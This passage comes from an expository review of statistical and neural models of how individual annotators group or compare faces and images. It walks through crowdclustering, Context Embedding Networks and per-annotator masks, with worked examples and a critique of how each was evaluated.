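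In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,682 people each arranged 20 faces on a screen so that those with similar personalities were close together. Each model used some of a person's arrangements to predict the distances in the others. The average judgments of other people correlated at 0.295 with the actual distances. Personal weights on shared dimensions raised this to 0.338, and a freer model, comparable to IDIOSCAL, reached 0.341, but the difference between these two models could easily be chance. The estimates for each person also agreed well when Higashi calculated them from separate sets of that person's arrangements, so they reflect something stable.

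This is encouraging for the simpler description, but the freer model had a small advantage in a companion experiment with White faces only. Higashi also warns that a model that learns its own dimensions can absorb some differences that it supposedly cannot represent. The comparison concerns differences between people, so it would not reveal an association between skin colour and masculinity that everyone shared.

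For paintings, the freer model was clearly better. Most people in one sample preferred figurative works, but 28% leaned towards abstract ones, and positive weights cannot represent that reversal. But these people were rating how much they liked the paintings, and opposite tastes need not affect a sorting task. Someone who loves abstract art and someone who hates it may both put the abstract paintings in one group.

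### From ratings to groupings

Bayesian crowdclustering, the model of Gomes and colleagues, keeps the shared map and works with sorted grids. It doesn't need any annotator to see all the images or to compare every pair. Each image has a position x, and each annotator j has a symmetric matrix Wⱼ and a single number τⱼ, the offset. For two images a and b, the model calculates

A = xₐ′ Wⱼ x_b + τⱼ,

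and the probability that the annotator puts them in the same group is

p(same) = 1 / (1 + e^(−A)).

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When A is 0 the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A grows and 0 as A falls.

If W is diagonal, the first part of A is the same sum of products that Carroll and Chang used. It is large when two images lie on the same side of the map's centre along an axis that matters to the annotator, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. In the four-face example, centring the map at zero puts face A at (−3, −3), B at (−3, 3), C at (3, −3) and D at (3, 3). Suppose an annotator has weights of 0.5 for gender and 0.02 for skin colour, in the same proportion as before, and an offset of 0. For the two women, the sum is 0.5 × 9 − 0.02 × 9 = 4.32, so the annotator groups them together with a probability of 98.7%. For the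 two dark-skinned faces, A and C, the sum is −4.32 and the probability is 1.3%.

The offset represents how readily someone puts images together. Raising it from 0 to 3 increases the probability of putting A and C together from 1.3% to 21%, with the annotator's weights unchanged. So in the earlier shapes example, the person who makes two groups and the person who makes four can have similar matrices but different offsets.

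Each annotator's matrix W need not be diagonal, so crowdclustering can represent an annotator who associates dark skin with masculinity. However, it shares a limitation with IDIOSCAL. Rotating the map and every annotator's matrix together leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a researcher cannot interpret an entry of W as that person's weight on gender. Gomes and colleagues instead describe annotators by the groups they make.

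### Groups that combine everyone's distinctions

These groups are the *atomic clusters*, which preserve every distinction that any annotator makes. In the earlier example, one person sorts objects by height and another sorts them by colour. Combining their sortings gives four atomic clusters (tall red, short red, tall blue and short blue), although neither person made four groups.

The model groups the images into clusters of points on the map, each with its own centre and spread. It uses a Dirichlet process mixture, so nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance. Each further cluster takes a random fraction of the probability left over from the earlier ones, so new clusters are always possible but tend to be small. An image that people find hard to place can lie between two clusters.

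The positions, the annotators' matrices and the clusters all have to be estimated from the labels at the same time, because the positions and matrices depend on each other and the clusters depend on both. Calculating their exact probabilities is not feasible, so Gomes and colleagues used a standard approximation, variational Bayes, which works roughly as follows.

1. Replace the true distribution of the unknowns with a simpler one, in which the positions, matrices, offsets and clusters vary independently of one another.
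2. Replace the logistic function with a bell-shaped curve that lies below it and is easier to integrate. This gives a lower bound on how well the model accounts for the labels.
3. Adjust one group of unknowns at a time to make the bound as high as possible while the others stay fixed, and repeat. Gomes and colleagues did this 100 times.

The procedure always reaches a solution that no single adjustment can improve, but a better one may exist. Sensible starting values came from estimating positions and annotators without any clusters, then finding clusters among the positions. The procedure then adjusted everything together.

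The map has four dimensions, since adding more produced no further clusters. A symmetric four-by-four matrix has ten separate entries, so with the offset the model describes each annotator by eleven numbers. One grid of 36 images provides 630 labels, far more than eleven, but the model wrongly treats these labels as independent evidence. It may therefore be far too confident about someone who has sorted only a grid or two.

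### Comparison with a single imaginary annotator

The version of crowdclustering that treats all the groupings as one person's work did worse than the full model on birds and stoneflies, as described earlier. Gomes and colleagues also tested two older methods for combining groupings, cluster ensembles and a consensus method based on matrix factorisation, neither of which describes individual annotators. The measure was the variation of information,

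VI = H(found | expert) + H(expert | found),

where H(found | expert) is the uncertainty that remains about an image's cluster once its expert category is known, and the other term is the reverse. Identical groupings score 0.

| Method | Birds | Stoneflies |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdclustering with individual annotators | 1.103 | 2.448 |
| Crowdclustering with one imaginary annotator | 1.721 | 2.735 |
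| Cluster ensembles | 1.256 | 3.836 |
| Matrix factorisation | 1.500 | 4.571 |

Describing individuals cost almost nothing in computing time. The birds took 18.5 minutes with individual descriptions and 18.1 without.

The size of the benefit is harder to judge. On the birds, the version with one imaginary annotator did worse than both older methods, which also ignore who did the sorting but had the advantage of being given the correct number of categories. Part of the large gap for birds may therefore come from how badly this particular model handles pooled labels. On the stoneflies, the same version still beat the older methods easily, so most of crowdclustering's lead over them must come from something other than the individual descriptions.

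The comparison is also limited because Gomes and colleagues asked people to sort both collections by species, which is difficult for non-experts. The annotators had the same goal and probably differed mainly in skill and in which features they took as signs of a species. An experiment in which some people preferred one valid criterion and others preferred another would test annotator priors more directly. It would need a different measure, because variation of information penalises any distinction that the expert did not make.

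The largest trial used 37,794 pictures of bags, earrings, ties and women's shoes. Crowdclustering found these four categories easily but none of the 27 subcategories, such as backpacks and totes. Gomes and colleagues attribute the missed subcategories to the limited context in each grid, as they do for the indoor scenes.

### What the individual tables showed

For each annotator, Gomes and colleagues calculated a table whose rows and columns are the atomic clusters. Each cell contains the probability that the annotator would group an image from one cluster with an image from the other. They call this a confusion table, though it requires no correct answers. For an annotator who sorts by height, the cell for tall red and tall blue would be close to 1, and the cell for tall red and short red would be close to 0. For an annotator who sorts by colour, these values would be reversed.

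The cells are predictions from the fitted model rather than counts, so the table can cover pairs of clusters that the annotator has hardly seen together. Errors in the map or the matrix also carry over into the table.

The scenes experiment had eleven clusters. Worker 9, who had completed 74 tasks, made distinctions close to the atomic clusters and separated bedrooms from the other indoor scenes. Worker 45, with 15 tasks, put all the indoor scenes together and also merged city streets with highways. The table for worker 29, whose single task looked largely random, matched the clusters poorly.

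Worker 45's groups look like worker 9's with some boundaries removed. In the height and colour example, by contrast, each person keeps a distinction that the other drops. The tables could show that pattern too, but the three that Gomes and colleagues discuss in detail are better evidence that workers differ in thoroughness than that they use competing criteria.

### One criterion per person

The main limit of crowdclustering is that each annotator's matrix and offset are the same for every grid they sort. INDSCAL likewise has one set of weights per person. This suits worker 24 from the celebrity-face experiment, who always used skin colour, but not worker 88, who used several attributes.

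Suppose an annotator sorts half of the grids by gender and half by skin colour, depending on which stands out. Across all grids, faces that match in both attributes always go together, faces that match in neither never do, and faces that match in exactly one go together half the time. Equal weights of 0.5 and an offset of 0 reproduce these rates almost perfectly. They give a probability of exactly one half for four of the six pairs in the example, whatever else is on the screen. But on any single grid, the annotator's choices about those four pairs are consistent with each other, because the attribute they are sorting by determines all four.

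The matrix therefore averages over the different criteria that a single person uses. Someone who switches criteria with the context, someone who picks one on a whim and someone who labels these pairs by tossing a coin can all end up with the same matrix. Gomes and colleagues leave open how to model the effect of the other images in a grid and how to model what annotators learn as they go. Separating these cases requires weights that can change from grid to grid but keep a part that is fixed for each person. Later neural models attempt this.

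## Separating the annotator from the images shown

*Clustering Without Knowing How To* (2022), which applies crowdclustering to photographs of clothes, describes the method's main advantage as letting each worker group objects by any attribute. Context Embedding Networks (Kim et al., released in 2017 and presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2018) allow that attribute to change from one grid of images to the next by adding a second set of weights specific to the grid. The model then treats each sorting as depending on both the worker and the images shown.

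### The three encoders

The model consists of three neural networks, called encoders because each turns its input into a short list of numbers.

| Encoder | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | One image | The image's position on a shared map |
| Worker encoder | The annotator's identity | One weight for each dimension of the map |
| Context encoder | The set of images in the grid | One weight for each dimension of the map |

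An ID such as "worker 24" carries no information about the person, so the worker encoder can only learn separate weights for each annotator from that annotator's own sortings. It therefore learns no weights for anyone absent from the training data.

The context encoder has more information to learn from because the grids overlap. In the face experiment, 620 grids of 24 images were drawn from a collection of 300, so each image appeared in about 50 grids. The encoder can use this overlap to learn which combinations of images tend to make an attribute stand out.

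For annotator a and grid g, the model adds the two sets of weights,

w = uₐ + v_g,

where uₐ comes from the worker encoder and v_g from the context encoder. None of the weights can be negative. The distance between images j and k is then

d(j, k) = √( Σₜ ( wₜ (xⱼₜ − xₖₜ) )² ).

This is nearly the formula of individual differences scaling. The main difference is that w depends on the grid as well as the person. The weights here multiply the differences before squaring, so they correspond to the multipliers in the earlier table of four faces.

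The change also helps to fix the axes of the map, whereas crowdclustering's map can rotate freely. In individual differences scaling, the axes are identifiable only if people weight them differently. Here, differences between grids can also make them identifiable. Even a crowd with identical priors could reveal the axes, provided that different attributes stood out on different grids. Kim and colleagues report that their embeddings are more interpretable than those of existing methods, and this is a likely reason.

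### Training on "same" and "different"

The three encoders learn together, by adjusting their outputs until the distances fit the pairwise labels. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, uses two margins. A pair labelled "same" adds to the loss if its distance is above the lower margin, and a pair labelled "different" adds to it if its distance is below the upper margin. A common way to write such a loss for one pair is

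"same": λ · max(0, d − m₁)²
"different": max(0, m₂ − d)²,

where m₁ is the lower margin, m₂ is the upper margin and λ is an extra weight on "same" labels.

Simpler losses of this type have only the upper margin and pull every "same" pair towards a distance of zero. But if one annotator puts all the women in one group, their images should not collapse into a single point, because another annotator may divide them by expression. With a lower margin, training stops pulling two images together once they are close enough.

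The extra weight λ is necessary because most pairs are usually labelled "different". Suppose an annotator divides 24 faces into four equal groups. Each group of six contains 15 pairs, so 60 of the 276 pairs are "same" and 216 are "different". With ten groups of two or three faces each, only 18 pairs are "same". A model that put every image far from every other would match about 93% of those labels without learning anything about the faces. With four groups, setting λ to 3.6 would give the two kinds of label equal total weight.

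The last part of the loss is a sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every weight above zero and so encourages the model to use few dimensions for each sorting. This makes the map easier to read. For example, if two faces differ only in gender and an annotator's distance between them should be 6, the map could put a difference of 6 on one axis with a weight of 1, or a difference of about 4.24 on each of two axes with a weight of 1 on both. The distance is the same, but the second solution has a total weight of 2, so its penalty is twice as large. The penalty therefore favours one axis per attribute. This only works if training also limits the size of the map, since otherwise the model could reduce the penalty without changing any distances by doubling all the positions and halving all the weights.

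All annotators have the same margins in this model, which has no equivalent of the offset that crowdclustering gives each annotator. It can represent how readily someone groups images only through the size of their weights, with smaller weights for someone who groups them readily and larger ones for someone who makes fine distinctions. An annotator's weights therefore mix their choice of attribute with their level of detail, although the proportions between the weights still give some information about the attribute.

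### Four faces and a strong prior

The four faces from the earlier map show how the sum of weights behaves. Women and men are 6 apart on the gender axis, and dark-skinned and light-skinned faces are 6 apart on the skin-colour axis. Suppose the margins are 3 and 4, and the model predicts "same" whenever the distance is below 3.5. Each pair of weights below lists gender first and skin colour second.

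| Annotator | Grid | Sum | Distance if only gender differs | Distance if only skin colour differs | Predicted grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.9) | 1.2 | 5.4 | By skin colour |
| (1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.1) | (1.1, 0.3) | 6.6 | 1.8 | By gender |
| (1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.8) | (1.1, 1.0) | 6.6 | 6.0 | Every face alone |

The model makes sensible predictions in the top and middle rows. In the top row, the annotator has no strong prior and skin colour stands out in the grid, so the model predicts a grouping by skin colour. In the middle row, nothing stands out and the annotator has a strong prior for gender, so the model predicts a grouping by gender.

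The bottom row combines the strong prior for gender with the grid in which skin colour stands out. The model predicts that this annotator will separate all four faces, although one would expect them to keep sorting by gender. The pairs that differ only in skin colour are still 6.0 apart, because the weights are non-negative and add together, so a strong prior can only increase distances. It can make the annotator attend to gender as well, but it cannot make them disregard skin colour.

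This limitation is awkward because it affects the example that Kim and colleagues use to motivate the model, in which annotator 3 groups faces by expression although gender stands out. The model can represent this only if the grid's weight on gender is too small to separate the faces without a contribution from the annotator. With a threshold of 3.5 and a difference of 6, the weight must be below about 0.58.

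The problem can stay hidden during training. Suppose the annotator in the bottom row sorts by gender and labels the two women "same". Their distance is 6.0, well above the lower margin, so training pushes it down. Lowering the annotator's own weight on skin colour from 0.2 to 0 only reduces the distance to 4.8, so the map or the grid's weight must also change. If the map stays fixed, the grid's weight must fall from 0.8 to 0.5 to remove the loss for this pair. The model would then fit the labels by underestimating how noticeable skin colour is in this grid. Labels from a second annotator who sorted the same grid by skin colour would push the weight back up. If only one person sorts each grid, there are no other labels to correct it.

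The error should reappear on a new grid, because the context encoder would estimate from the images that skin colour stands out, and the sum would again be too large. If so, the model's mistakes about people with strong priors should mostly come from separating pairs that those people put together.

Other ways of combining the weights would avoid this. If annotators could have negative weights, such as (1, −0.7), the sum for the same grid would be (1.1, 0.1) and the model would predict a grouping by gender. Keeping only the dimension with the largest sum would also work here, since 1.1 is more than 1.0, but this rule could not represent annotators who sort by two attributes at once.

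### Predicting how people sort faces

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues used 300 photographs from CelebA, a large public collection of celebrity faces. The 620 completed grids give each pair of images an average of about four labels. Each of those labels may come from a person using a different attribute, so estimating similarity for each pair separately would be hopeless.

To compare the models, Kim and colleagues kept some grids out of training and predicted their pairwise labels.

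| Model | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Crowdclustering | 59.1% |
| Worker encoder without context | 62.1% |
| Context encoder without annotators | 65.2% |
| Both encoders | 69.8% |
| Model told the attributes | 77.3% |

In comparisons between versions of the same model, adding the context to the worker encoder improved performance by 7.7 percentage points, and adding the annotator to the context encoder improved it by 4.6. The context and the annotator therefore each provide information that the other lacks. For these faces, knowing the images was more useful than knowing the annotator.

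Knowing the annotator improves the prediction by 4.6 points, which is good evidence that people carried something from one grid to the next. The grids were random, so an annotator's identity can't help predict which images a new grid will contain, and can only improve the prediction through habits the annotator has shown before. But some of these habits may concern the level of detail, since someone who always makes eight groups will produce more "different" labels than someone who makes two, whatever attribute they use. The gain therefore cannot all be attributed to preferences for particular attributes.

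Crowdclustering also describes individual annotators, but it did three points worse than the worker encoder without context. Some of the newer method's lead over crowdclustering therefore comes from other parts of the method, such as its neural networks or its loss.

The bottom row of the table gives an idea of how much improvement was possible, since even a model that received the attributes got more than a fifth of the labels wrong. The 19.1% of tasks that departed from the instruction or showed no clear grouping probably explain much of this error. If such tasks were equally common among the held-out grids, and the model got only half of their labels right, its accuracy on the rest would be about 84%. Attributes such as expression also come in degrees, so two people who both sort by expression may draw the line in different places. The full model closed about half of the gap between the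 worker encoder without context and the model that received the attributes.

These percentages are less precise than the number of labels makes them look, because a model that gets a grid's attribute wrong will get many of that grid's 276 labels wrong together. If a tenth of the grids (62) were held out and accuracy varied across grids with a standard deviation of 15 points, each percentage would have a standard error of almost two points. Comparing models on the same grids reduces the uncertainty somewhat, because a difficult grid is difficult for all of them. The 7.7-point gain from context is still large relative to this error, but the three-point lead over crowdclustering is less certain.

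In the retina experiment described earlier, by contrast, most of the gain came from knowing the annotator, and the context added only a little. The faces had several attributes that anyone can see at a glance, so people had more reason to switch between them. Kim and colleagues also tested the model on bird images, and conclude that for all three collections, modelling both the annotator and the context gave more interpretable embeddings than existing approaches.

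### Four annotators and their choices

The four face annotators described at the beginning show the range of habits that the worker encoder has to represent. Workers 24, 35 and 45 each kept mainly to one attribute, so the encoder should ideally give each of them a large weight on one dimension. Worker 88 moved between attributes and should get small weights on every dimension, so that the context determines the attribute used.

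Worker 24, the most striking of the four, used skin colour in all ten tasks. Skin colour was one of the four attributes on offer, so the record does not show that this person would sort people by it without being prompted. Including it in the list may have made the choice more likely by showing annotators that the researchers considered it an acceptable answer.

Anyone who looks through 94 annotators' records will notice the most extreme one, which may also have arisen by chance. If each of the four attributes were equally likely to stand out, a particular annotator without a prior would have about a 1 in 260,000 chance of choosing the same attribute ten times in a row. The chance of finding at least one such streak among 94 annotators would still be only about 1 in 2,800, so picking out the most extreme record hardly matters. But skin colour may stand out more often than gaze. If it stood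 out in half of all random grids, the chance that at least one of 94 annotators would use it ten times in a row just by following the context could be as high as 9%. The case for a prior is therefore stronger if other annotators used skin colour on only a minority of their grids.

A run of ten can also begin by accident. A worker may use skin colour on the first grid because it stands out there, then keep using it because repeating a criterion is quicker than choosing a new one. The worker encoder would give this person a large weight on skin colour, which would be right for predicting the eleventh grid but might be wrong a month later if a different attribute stood out on the first grid. Only a second session on another day could show whether the preference lasts beyond the first session.

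Worker 88's choices are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues attribute the changes in them to context, which can be checked directly because the model's context encoder estimates which attribute stands out in each grid. If those estimates match worker 88's choices on grids that the encoder did not train on, the explanation is good. If they don't, the worker may just have liked variety. The reason for using new grids also affects several of the experiment's other results.

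### What the context encoder could memorise

Only one person seems to have sorted each grid, so the context encoder could memorise what that person chose. Two random grids of 24 images from a collection of 300 have, on average, only about two images in common, so a handful of images is enough to recognise a grid. A flexible network could learn that one set of images goes with skin colour and another with gaze without learning why, and one person's choice would then look like an effect of the images.

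The context encoder could memorise the ten grids that worker 24 sorted and give each one a large skin-colour weight. The model would fit the labels equally well, but the worker encoder would capture none of this person's prior. Even without memorisation, the model can shift weight between annotators and grids without changing its predictions, and this ambiguity needs a separate test.

At least 36 of the 94 annotators also sorted fewer than the required ten grids, unless the total of 620 grids leaves out some discarded work. Having fewer grids from a person makes it easier to mistake the effect of an unusual screen for that person's habit, and holding some grids back for testing leaves even fewer for training.

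One of the more impressive results is hard to interpret for the same reason. Kim and colleagues report that the model recovered the attribute behind a sorting more than 85% of the time, but they do not say that this figure comes from held-out grids. If it comes from training grids, the context encoder may have learned the choice of attribute from the labels themselves. The result would still show that the map has dimensions corresponding to gender, expression and so on, but not that the model can predict which one an annotator will use.

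A rough calculation suggests that the model is less successful on new grids. Suppose it predicts 77.3% of labels correctly when it has the right attribute, like the model that received the attributes, and 50% when it has the wrong one. If it had the right attribute for 85% of new grids, it would predict about 73% of their labels correctly. It actually predicts 69.8%, which corresponds to having the right attribute for roughly 73% of grids. This is only an indication, because the 50% is a guess and the model can hedge between attributes instead of choosing one.

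The results on held-out grids do, however, rule out the worst possibility, that the context encoder had only memorised its training grids. If it had, it would have produced more or less arbitrary weights for new grids, and adding it to the worker encoder should have made the predictions worse. Instead, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 69.8%, so the context encoder must have learned something about how images make an attribute stand out, and what it learned applies to grids nobody had sorted before.

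The model may still have memorised some choices. A network can learn a general rule and also store the exceptions to it, and for annotators with strong priors the exceptions are the grids on which they ignored what stood out. The model would then predict sortings of new grids well, but its worker encoder would give those annotators weights that are too small. So the experiment supports using the model to predict sortings more than it supports reading the weights as measurements of each annotator. Giving every grid to several annotators would have helped with both problems, because the context encoder cannot memorise one attribute for a grid that three people have sorted in three different ways.

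### Later models of annotators and of context

More recent work has improved both halves of the model separately. The worker encoder's only input is an annotator's identity, so it cannot describe a new annotator. Higashi replaces the identity with a small sample of the person's judgments. An encoder that ignores the order of the judgments condenses them into four numbers, and a decoder turns these into a positive weight for each of the eight dimensions of a shared map. A researcher can then estimate a new annotator's weights without retraining the model.

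Higashi tested this on people who were not included in training, among them 2,501 raters of facial attractiveness. After 20 ratings from a person, the model's predictions for the other faces correlated at 0.622 with that person's actual ratings, compared with 0.590 for the average of other people's ratings. For faces new to both the person and the model, the correlation rose from 0.416 to 0.441. These gains are small but consistent, and crowd workers who may leave after a few tasks can realistically provide 10 to 20 judgments.

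The model has no term for the other images on the screen. That matters little when people rate one face at a time, but in the experiments where people arranged faces by personality, each trial showed three to eight faces. The other faces could have influenced how people placed each one, and the model can only represent that influence as noise, or as part of the annotator's bias if the same faces kept appearing together.

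*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) models how the images shown together affect people's judgments. Its model starts from the features that large pretrained vision networks extract from images of everyday objects and animals. In one example, the task is to find the odd one out among a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context chooses the dog, because the other two are vehicles. When the three images appear with a picture of a deer, people choose the canoe, and so does the model with context.

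To calculate how similar images i and j are in context c, the model uses

s(i, j | c) = xᵢ′ A_c xⱼ,

where the matrix A_c comes from the features of the context image through a single layer of the network. The pair with the highest similarity stays together, and the remaining image is the odd one out. A_c can stretch the map in any direction, whereas the weights of Kim and colleagues apply to one axis at a time. This makes the model more flexible, but nobody can read an entry of A_c as the importance of an attribute.

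Born and colleagues trained their model on just over a million trials and tested it on about 126,000 others. With the three pretrained networks that had already been adjusted to match human judgments, accuracy was 58.5% to 59.8% without context and 67.2% to 68.7% with it. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Memorising the training set cannot explain gains of about nine points on so many held-out trials.

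Some of the improvement may nevertheless come from how Born and colleagues constructed the task. In the original experiment, participants saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like the central one. Born and colleagues turned these choices into odd-one-out questions by combining the two chosen images with one that the participant had not chosen. They treated the unchosen image as the odd one out and used the central image as the context. The correct answer is therefore always an image that the participant considered less like the context image than the other two.

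A model could find the chosen pair by comparing each of the three images with the context, without changing how it compares them with each other. The formula allows this because, if A_c is built from the context image's own features, s(i, j | c) becomes the similarity of i to c multiplied by the similarity of j to c. As long as the similarities are positive, this product is highest for the two images most like the context. A model without access to the context image cannot do this. Born and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that participants never had to consider the two chosen images similar to each other.

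The context here is also a single image that participants were told to use as a reference. In a grid of faces, annotators are not told what to compare with, and an attribute stands out because of how all 24 images vary. Success with an explicit reference image therefore does not guarantee success with a grid.

Only one participant judged each trial, just as only one annotator seems to have sorted each grid of faces, and the model has no term for the participant. If some people tend to compare images by colour and others by type of object, the model can learn only the average effect of context across all of them. The dataset records who made each judgment, since Born and colleagues split every participant's trials proportionally between training and testing. Researchers could therefore add a worker encoder to the model and measure how much it improves predictions for new trials.

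## Estimating priors in face similarity judgments

*A View From Somewhere* records which annotator made each of its 638,180 odd-one-out choices, so Andrews and colleagues could estimate a prior for each annotator. They also asked annotators for their age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity, which makes it possible to check whether people with similar backgrounds have similar priors.

Andrews and colleagues told annotators to ignore pose, expression, lighting, accessories and background. They discarded about 65,000 further choices by people who answered very fast, kept picking the same position on the screen or left answers blank. Someone who mostly clicks on the left-hand face has a stable habit, but it is unrelated to how they compare faces.

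### A mask for each annotator

The model uses a neural network to give each photograph a position x on a shared map, with no negative coordinates. Each annotator a has a *mask*, which is a list of numbers m between 0 and 1, one for each dimension of the map. The similarity of faces i and j for that annotator is

simₐ(i, j) = Σₜ (mₐₜ xᵢₜ)(mₐₜ xⱼₜ).

A mask value of 1 leaves a dimension as it is, and a value of 0 removes it. The annotator will probably keep the most similar pair together, so the probability of choosing face k as the odd one out is

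p(k) = e^sim(i, j) / (e^sim(i, j) + e^sim(i, k) + e^sim(j, k)).

Suppose the map has one dimension for looking like a woman and one for dark skin, and a face scores 2 on each dimension if it has that attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Of the earlier faces, the dark-skinned woman A is then at (2, 2), the light-skinned woman B at (2, 0) and the dark-skinned man C at (0, 2).

| Mask (woman, dark skin) | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
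|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 4% | 5% | 91% |
| (0.3, 0.9) | 4% | 91% | 5% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| (0.45, 0.15) | 23% | 25% | 52% |

The mask in the bottom row is half the size of the one in the top row. The most likely choice is the same, but the model gives it a much lower probability. The proportions within a mask therefore describe which attributes a person uses, and its overall size describes how consistently they use them. Only the proportions affect which face the model predicts. Masks have an advantage over the weights in Context Embedding Networks, which reflect both a person's choice of attribute and how finely they divide a grid. In an odd-one-out task everyone picks exactly one face, so differences in level of detail can't affect the mask.

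In Context Embedding Networks, a strong prior can add to the grid's weights but never reduce them. Masks also avoid this problem because they multiply, so a value near 0 can represent an annotator who disregards skin colour completely. However, the mask model has no separate term for context. The third face competes with the other two but cannot change how similar they are, so the model cannot represent an annotator who pays more attention to skin colour when the third face's skin colour is different.

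Training minimises a loss with four parts. The main part penalises the model for giving a low probability to the choices that annotators made. The second increases with the coordinates of the faces, which favours using few dimensions, and the third penalises negative values before the network sets them to zero. The fourth penalises large values of the unconstrained parameters that the model converts into mask values with the logistic function. Because this function turns 0 into 0.5, an annotator with few judgments will tend to have a mask close to 0.5 everywhere. This is a sensible default, but it makes the mask depend partly on how many judgments the annotator made.

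Andrews and colleagues trained one version of the model by learning the map and the masks together. For a second version, they trained a map without masks, then froze it and learned only the masks. An advantage of learning the masks later is that they cannot alter the map, so they all apply to dimensions that the researchers have already examined.

The map without masks needed 22 dimensions. People shown faces ordered along each dimension described it in terms such as gender, ancestry, age, face shape and facial hair. Two dimensions corresponded to smiling and neutral expressions, so some annotators had evidently used expression despite being told to ignore it. Eight of the 22 were near copies of another dimension, with correlations above 0.9. This makes single mask values hard to interpret, because an annotator who relies on an attribute could have a high value on either copy.

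### Swapping the annotators

To test whether the masks help, Andrews and colleagues collected 22 to 25 judgments on each of 1,000 new triplets. A model that ignores who is answering can predict at most 65.5% of these judgments correctly, by always choosing the majority's answer. The model reached 62.0% without masks and 67.4% with jointly learned masks, slightly above that limit.

A harder test used 56 faces that the model had never seen, with 80,300 judgments covering every possible triplet. Accuracy was 57.5% without masks and 61.7% with them. Andrews and colleagues then randomly swapped the annotators attached to these judgments, so that the model predicted most choices with somebody else's mask. Over 100 repetitions, accuracy fell to an average of 52.8%. (Their text credits the original 61.7% to the masks learned afterwards, while their table of results gives those masks 61.4% and the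 jointly learned ones 61.7%. The difference hardly matters for the test.)

The drop of 8.9 points is good evidence that people differ in stable ways. The faces were new, so the masks cannot have helped by storing answers about particular faces. But the drop is larger than the model's gain from knowing the annotator. Compared with using no mask, the right mask adds 4.2 points and a wrong one subtracts 4.7. A researcher who is unsure which annotator gave an answer would do better to use no mask.

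Higashi found the same pattern among 150 people who had arranged faces by personality. Predictions from a person's own estimated weights correlated at 0.352 with their arrangements, compared with 0.302 for predictions from the average of other people's judgments and 0.259 for predictions from another individual's weights. Another individual's weights gave better predictions the more closely they resembled the person's own.

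### Describing someone new

The model of Andrews and colleagues can position a new face from its pixels, but like the worker encoder in Context Embedding Networks, it has no weights for annotators who were absent from training. If the masks come from the later fitting, a researcher can add a mask for a new annotator without changing the map, but needs enough of that person's judgments to estimate 22 weights.

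Higashi's encoder needs far fewer because it learns from other people how to interpret a small sample. On each pass through the training data, the program randomly splits each person's judgments into two parts, estimates the person's weights from one and predicts the other, which trains the encoder to work from limited evidence. For the evaluation, Higashi held out a tenth of the people at a time from training and treated them as newcomers.

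This training helps most when judgments are scarce. Higashi also tried fitting each newcomer's description directly to their judgments, without the encoder. The two approaches did about equally well with 20 to 50 judgments or more, but the encoder did better with fewer.

On the triplets of 56 faces from *A View From Somewhere*, the encoder used 20 judgments from each of 504 new annotators, and accuracy on their other triplets rose from 58.8% to 65.0%. Some of the same faces appeared in both sets of triplets. When Higashi estimated the annotators' weights from judgments of other faces, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.9%. This gain of 5.5 points is at least as large as the 4.2 points from the masks, even though the masks were trained on the annotators being tested. The comparison is rough because the two analyses did not include exactly the same people.

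The weights also predicted people's choices better than a majority vote did. For the 1,000 triplets with many judgments each, Higashi predicted each person's choice from the majority vote of about 23 others, and this prediction was right 62.5% of the time. Predictions using weights estimated from about 130 of the person's own earlier judgments were right 64.2% of the time. (The majority's 65.5% in the earlier analysis is higher partly because it counts each person's own vote.) The difference of 1.7 points is small, but it means that a person's earlier choices can be more informative than the choices of about 23 other people on the same faces.

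These descriptions are only moderately stable over time. When some participants in the arrangement experiments repeated the task on a later day, their two estimated descriptions agreed at 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for two estimates from the same session. The later estimates still predicted the earlier arrangements better than the average person's judgments did. So part of what the encoder measures lasts beyond a single session, which the records of the people who sorted celebrity faces could not show.

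### How freely the model should let people differ

Higashi used the encoder to compare four models, each of which includes the one before it. The table shows them for ratings of a single face, the easiest case to explain. In the formulas, f is the face's position on the map, w is the set of weights everyone shares, and the other letters are quantities that vary from person to person. The formulas leave out a constant for how high or low someone rates in general.

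| Model | How people can differ | Predicted rating of face i |
|---|---|---|
| No differences | Not at all | Σₜ wₜ fᵢₜ |
| Same-sign reweighting | In how much each dimension counts | Σₜ sₜ wₜ fᵢₜ, with every s positive |
| Free linear transform | Also in direction | Σₜ (wₜ + vₜ) fᵢₜ |
| Image-specific offsets | Also in reactions to single images | Σₜ (wₜ + vₜ) fᵢₜ + uᵢ |

Suppose most people rate smiling faces as more attractive. Reweighting can describe someone who cares a lot about smiles or hardly at all, but only the free linear transform can describe someone who prefers unsmiling faces. The offsets could also describe someone who likes one particular face for reasons unrelated to its position on the map.

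For similarity judgments, reweighting corresponds to individual differences scaling, and the free linear transform corresponds to IDIOSCAL. Only the free transform can represent an individual annotator's association between dark skin and masculinity.

The next table gives the results for faces. For triplets the numbers are changes in the proportion of correct predictions, and for the other tasks they are changes in correlation.

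| Task | People | Gain from reweighting | Further gain from the free transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplets of 56 varied faces | 504 | +0.061 | −0.009 |
| Triplets of 4,921 varied faces | 1,283 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Triplets of 100 faces, still images | 1,219 | +0.007 | −0.003 |
| Attractiveness of 102 faces | 2,501 | +0.033 | +0.001 |
| Arrangements of White, Black and Asian faces | 1,682 | +0.039 | +0.002 |
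| Arrangements of White faces only | 1,751 | +0.001 | +0.018 |
| Attractiveness of 5,500 faces | 60 | +0.001 | +0.006 |

In most of these datasets, reweighting accounts for nearly everything the models can predict about individual people. The clearest exception is the experiment with only White faces, where the free transform improved predictions but reweighting did not. People's arrangements were less consistent in that experiment, and Higashi found that in simulations with equally noisy data, reweighting gave no gain even when the simulated people differed in their weights. It is therefore unclear what the free transform captured.

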